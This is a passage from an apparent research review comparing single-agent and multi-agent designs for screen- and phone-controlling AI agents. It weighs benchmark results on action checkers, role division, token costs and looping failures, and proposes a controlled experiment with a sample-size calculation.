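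Many of these errors aren't contradictions in the sense used so far. Annotators also labelled an action as faulty if a click was aimed at the right button but landed too far from it. Of the failures that Mi and colleagues studied before designing the corrector, 57% had wrong details such as coordinates, 29% had the wrong type of action, and 14% used commands that didn't exist.

The checker can't determine whether the thought itself is sound. In one failed run, the agent's thought wrongly stated that it had switched the camera to another mode, and the agent then pressed the button to start shooting. The action followed from the thought, so the checker found no mismatch.

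To see what each part contributed, Mi and colleagues added them one at a time to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 2025 model, on AndroidWorld's 116 live tasks:

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 35.0% |
| Reflection added | 38.8% |
| Corrector added | 47.4% |
| Checker added | 61.2% |
| Written tips for particular apps added | 68.1% |

The checker added 13.8 points, or about 16 tasks, to a system that already had a corrector. Mi and colleagues think it helped partly by keeping the corrector from changing sound actions. If so, an extra model that edits every action can introduce errors as well as fix them.

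The result is good evidence that checking each action before it is taken helps, but it doesn't show that any second model would work as the checker. Mi and colleagues trained the checker on labelled steps from AndroidWorld, wrote the tips for its apps, and then tested the system on the same benchmark.

Checks after an action can also mislead an agent. *MobileUse* (2025) argues that single agents struggle to plan, reason and locate targets at once, but it also warns that frequent reflection slows an agent down and causes errors when the reflecting model misjudges the screen. In Mobile-Agent-v2, the reflection agent's accuracy fell to 78.8% on the harder instructions for external apps in the non-English test. The system went back when this agent judged that an action had led to the wrong page, so a wrong judgment could undo a correct step.

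### Keeping the model the same

A fair test of whether dividing the work among models helps has to use the same underlying model, or backbone, in both systems. Otherwise the divided system may do better just because one of its models is better.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in three roles. A manager keeps a record of the task and sets one subtask at a time. An executor carries out each subtask with a fresh history, and an auditor inspects the result but may not change it. The manager marks a requirement as done only if the auditor confirms it.

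The phone-control system from Favreau and colleagues has five roles: planning, tracking subgoals, reading the device, deciding and executing. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, for deciding. They ran 90 AndroidWorld tasks once with the full system and once with a version that gave all the work to a single agent but kept most of the other mechanisms.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, except in the last row, which gives average scores out of 100:

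| Test | One agent | Divided | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favreau and colleagues, AndroidWorld | 53.3 | 79.4 | Loop detector inactive in the single agent |
| Ma and colleagues, WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8 | 80.7 | 2.3 times the tokens |
| Ma and colleagues, OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 8.3 | Command line added, 3.6 times the output tokens |
| Ma and colleagues, 17 WeaveBench games, Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.0 | 80.9 | 33% fewer tokens |

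The OSWorld 2.0 comparison is the weakest. The single agent issued one screen action at a time, while the divided system could also use the command line. The difference is six tasks out of 108, and either the command line or the extra computation could explain it.

Ma and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, again giving only the divided system command-line access. Their table gives 20.6% and 35.3% on 34 tasks, while their abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%. Both pairs fit 7 and 12 completed tasks, but the abstract's percentages would require a total of 35 tasks.

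WeaveBench is a better test because its 114 tasks require both the screen and the command line, which the single agent and the divided system could both use. The divided system completed about 33 more tasks, but it used more than twice as many tokens. Ma and colleagues didn't give the single agent the same budget for retries or checks.

### More roles or more computation?

The games subset comes closest to separating the effect of dividing the system from the effect of extra computation. With Opus 4.7, the divided system scored higher while using an average of 11.1 million tokens per task, compared with 16.5 million for the undivided one. Extra computation therefore can't fully explain the average gain. It may explain part of it, because four of the 17 games account for about three-quarters of the improvement, and the divided system used more tokens in two of those four.

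With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the average score on the same games rose from 52.4 to 73.3, but token use more than tripled, so the token savings with Opus don't extend to every model. Ma and colleagues suggest that a weaker model needs more rounds of correction.

The divided system also helped on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where it raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens. This result supports using a separate task record and auditor, but the tasks don't test grounding because they involve no screenshots or clicks.

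One WeaveBench example shows how a divided system could help with loops. The single agent recognised that a dialog in Wireshark, a network analysis program, wasn't responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. In the divided system, the manager recorded the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later executors collected that evidence another way. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. However, Ma and colleagues chose this example and don't report how often either system looped.

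The executor in their system still reads the screen, writes its thoughts and issues its actions, as a single agent does. Their results are therefore relevant to the shared history and the missing check, but not to whether these three jobs compete within one output.

The best evidence for that part of the argument is probably Bu and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5.1 recovered from mistakes far more often when a separate model located its click targets. But the second model may have helped only because it was better at clicking.

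### What did the five roles fix?

Favreau and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to any single cause, including computation. Their divided system and the single agent with the other mechanisms differed by 26.1 points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6). The inactive loop detector is unlikely to matter much, since removing it from the full system had almost no effect.

A simpler single agent completed 41.7% of the tasks, but it is a poor baseline for the effect of dividing the work among models because it had only a text description of the screen, without screenshots. It typically took 137 seconds per task, compared with 281 for the full system. The paper doesn't give the time for the fairer single agent, so it is unclear how much extra computation the division required.

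The system completed 78.9% of tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro in every role, and 79.4% with the small Qwen3-VL-8B in every role except deciding. When the small model also made the decisions, the rate fell to 10.0%. So the benefit of dividing the work didn't come from adding other strong models.

But the simpler single agent's failures don't look much like overload. Of its 105 failures, 31 were errors in reading the screen or locating a target, 20 were loops and only 12 involved lost progress or outdated information. None was labeled as a mix-up of plans and execution records in the agent's history, although that was one of the problems the designers had set out to solve.

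Suppose that dividing the work had prevented all the loops and history problems, and that every one of those runs had then succeeded. Over the 180 runs, the gain would have been:

(20 + 12) / 180 ≈ 18 points

That is less than the 26.1 points measured against the better single agent, which presumably had fewer such failures. Dividing the work must have helped in other ways, perhaps through better plans or more chances to correct mistakes. The single-agent version may also have done worse because the developers had designed the rest of the system around five roles.

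### Single models with high scores

Qwen-CUA and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored above 83% on OSWorld-Verified with one model controlling the screen. These scores are evidence against the idea that one model can't handle all the jobs, which would imply that single agents fall behind as tasks become harder to coordinate. Surfer 2 reached 60.1% on OSWorld in October 2025. Andreux and colleagues put the best score at that time, with code allowed, at 69.9%, for Agent S3, which picks the best of several attempts.

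These scores show that a single model can do the work, but they don't rule out a benefit from dividing it among several models. The single models are newer, and Surfer 2 was tested on the original OSWorld. None of these comparisons tested Qwen-CUA's model both on its own and as part of a divided system.

The order is reversed on AndroidWorld, where Favreau and colleagues list five agent systems at 100% on the public leaderboard in November 2026, while the best single end-to-end model had 80.2%. That model has only 9 billion parameters, which may explain its lower score.

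Training a single model can also provide some of the benefit of adding more models. UI-Venus and D-Artemis both used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but UI-Venus trained it to operate screens, while D-Artemis combined it with other agents. UI-Venus completed 65.9% of AndroidWorld tasks. D-Artemis completed 61.2% without its tips and 68.1% with them, so the two approaches performed similarly.

A single model can also take on some of the other roles. In *HyMobileAgent* (2026), one phone model outputs the current state, the long-term plan, the next plan, the action and the expected result together. It also has a routine for reconsidering after several steps without progress. Hu and colleagues reduced contradictions within one model by rewarding agreement during training. Neither approach provides an independent check, but both weaken the claim that every role needs its own model.

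### Teams repeat themselves too

Dividing the work among several agents doesn't eliminate either failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs by seven multi-agent systems on coding, maths and general tasks, and labelled the failures by type. Unnecessary repetition of completed steps made up 15.7% of the labelled failures, and mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action made up 13.2%.

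Together these make up 28.9% of the failures. This isn't the percentage of runs affected, because one run can contain several failures and another none. For example, if 100 runs contained 200 labelled failures, 31 of them repetitions, the repetitions could be in 31 different runs or in far fewer. The percentage therefore doesn't show how likely a run is to contain a repetition.

The study shows that having several agents doesn't prevent an individual agent from contradicting itself, or the team from repeating finished work. It doesn't show that teams repeat themselves more than single agents do, because it had no matching single-agent group. The systems worked mainly through text, so possibly none of the mismatches involved a misplaced click.

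*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues instead that step repetition, as Cemri and colleagues define it, requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent has its own context. That may hold for repetition caused by how a team shares its work, but an agent with its own context can still click the same unresponsive button twice, as single-agent loops show. Separate contexts can also leave one agent without information about what another has done, as in the *OS-Marathon* expense report.

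The same taxonomy includes failures caused by delegation, such as handing out work without integrating the results. Using separate models to plan and click prevents the plan and the click from contradicting each other within a single output, but they can now diverge between models.

### The missing experiment

The same-backbone comparisons isolate the effect of dividing the roles less cleanly than their headline gains suggest. Mi and colleagues isolate the effect of a trained checker within their own system. Favreau and colleagues compare five roles with one, but the number of calls may also differ. Ma and colleagues show that a separate task record and auditor can help without using more tokens, at least for one model on 17 games. None of these papers reports how often contradictions or loops occurred with and without dividing the roles.

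A direct test would run one current model on the same live tasks, with the same tools and token limit, in five versions:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Single agent | Nothing |
| Separate action | One call writes the thought, and another turns it into an action |
| Separate history | One call manages the task, and fresh executors carry out the subtasks |
| Checker | Another call compares each thought with the action before it runs |
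| Extra computation | The single agent makes each decision twice and then chooses between the two answers |

The last version controls for computation. If it reduced contradictions as much as the checker did, the benefit wouldn't depend on having a separate role. The same model would fill every role, so the result couldn't come from a more accurate clicking model.

Researchers would compare the action executed at each step with the thought that led to it. Where separate calls produce the thought and the action, they would compare across the two calls so that they also count contradictions introduced at the hand-off. They would use both the screens and the commands to count loops, and would score contradictions and loops separately from task success.

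The test wouldn't need thousands of tasks to detect a moderate change in contradictions. Suppose that 15% of the single agent's steps contain one and that the checker reduces this to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent steps needed in each version is about:

7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Steps from the same run aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can affect many of them. The researchers would therefore need more than 680 steps, spread over many tasks, and would have to calculate the uncertainty by task rather than by step.
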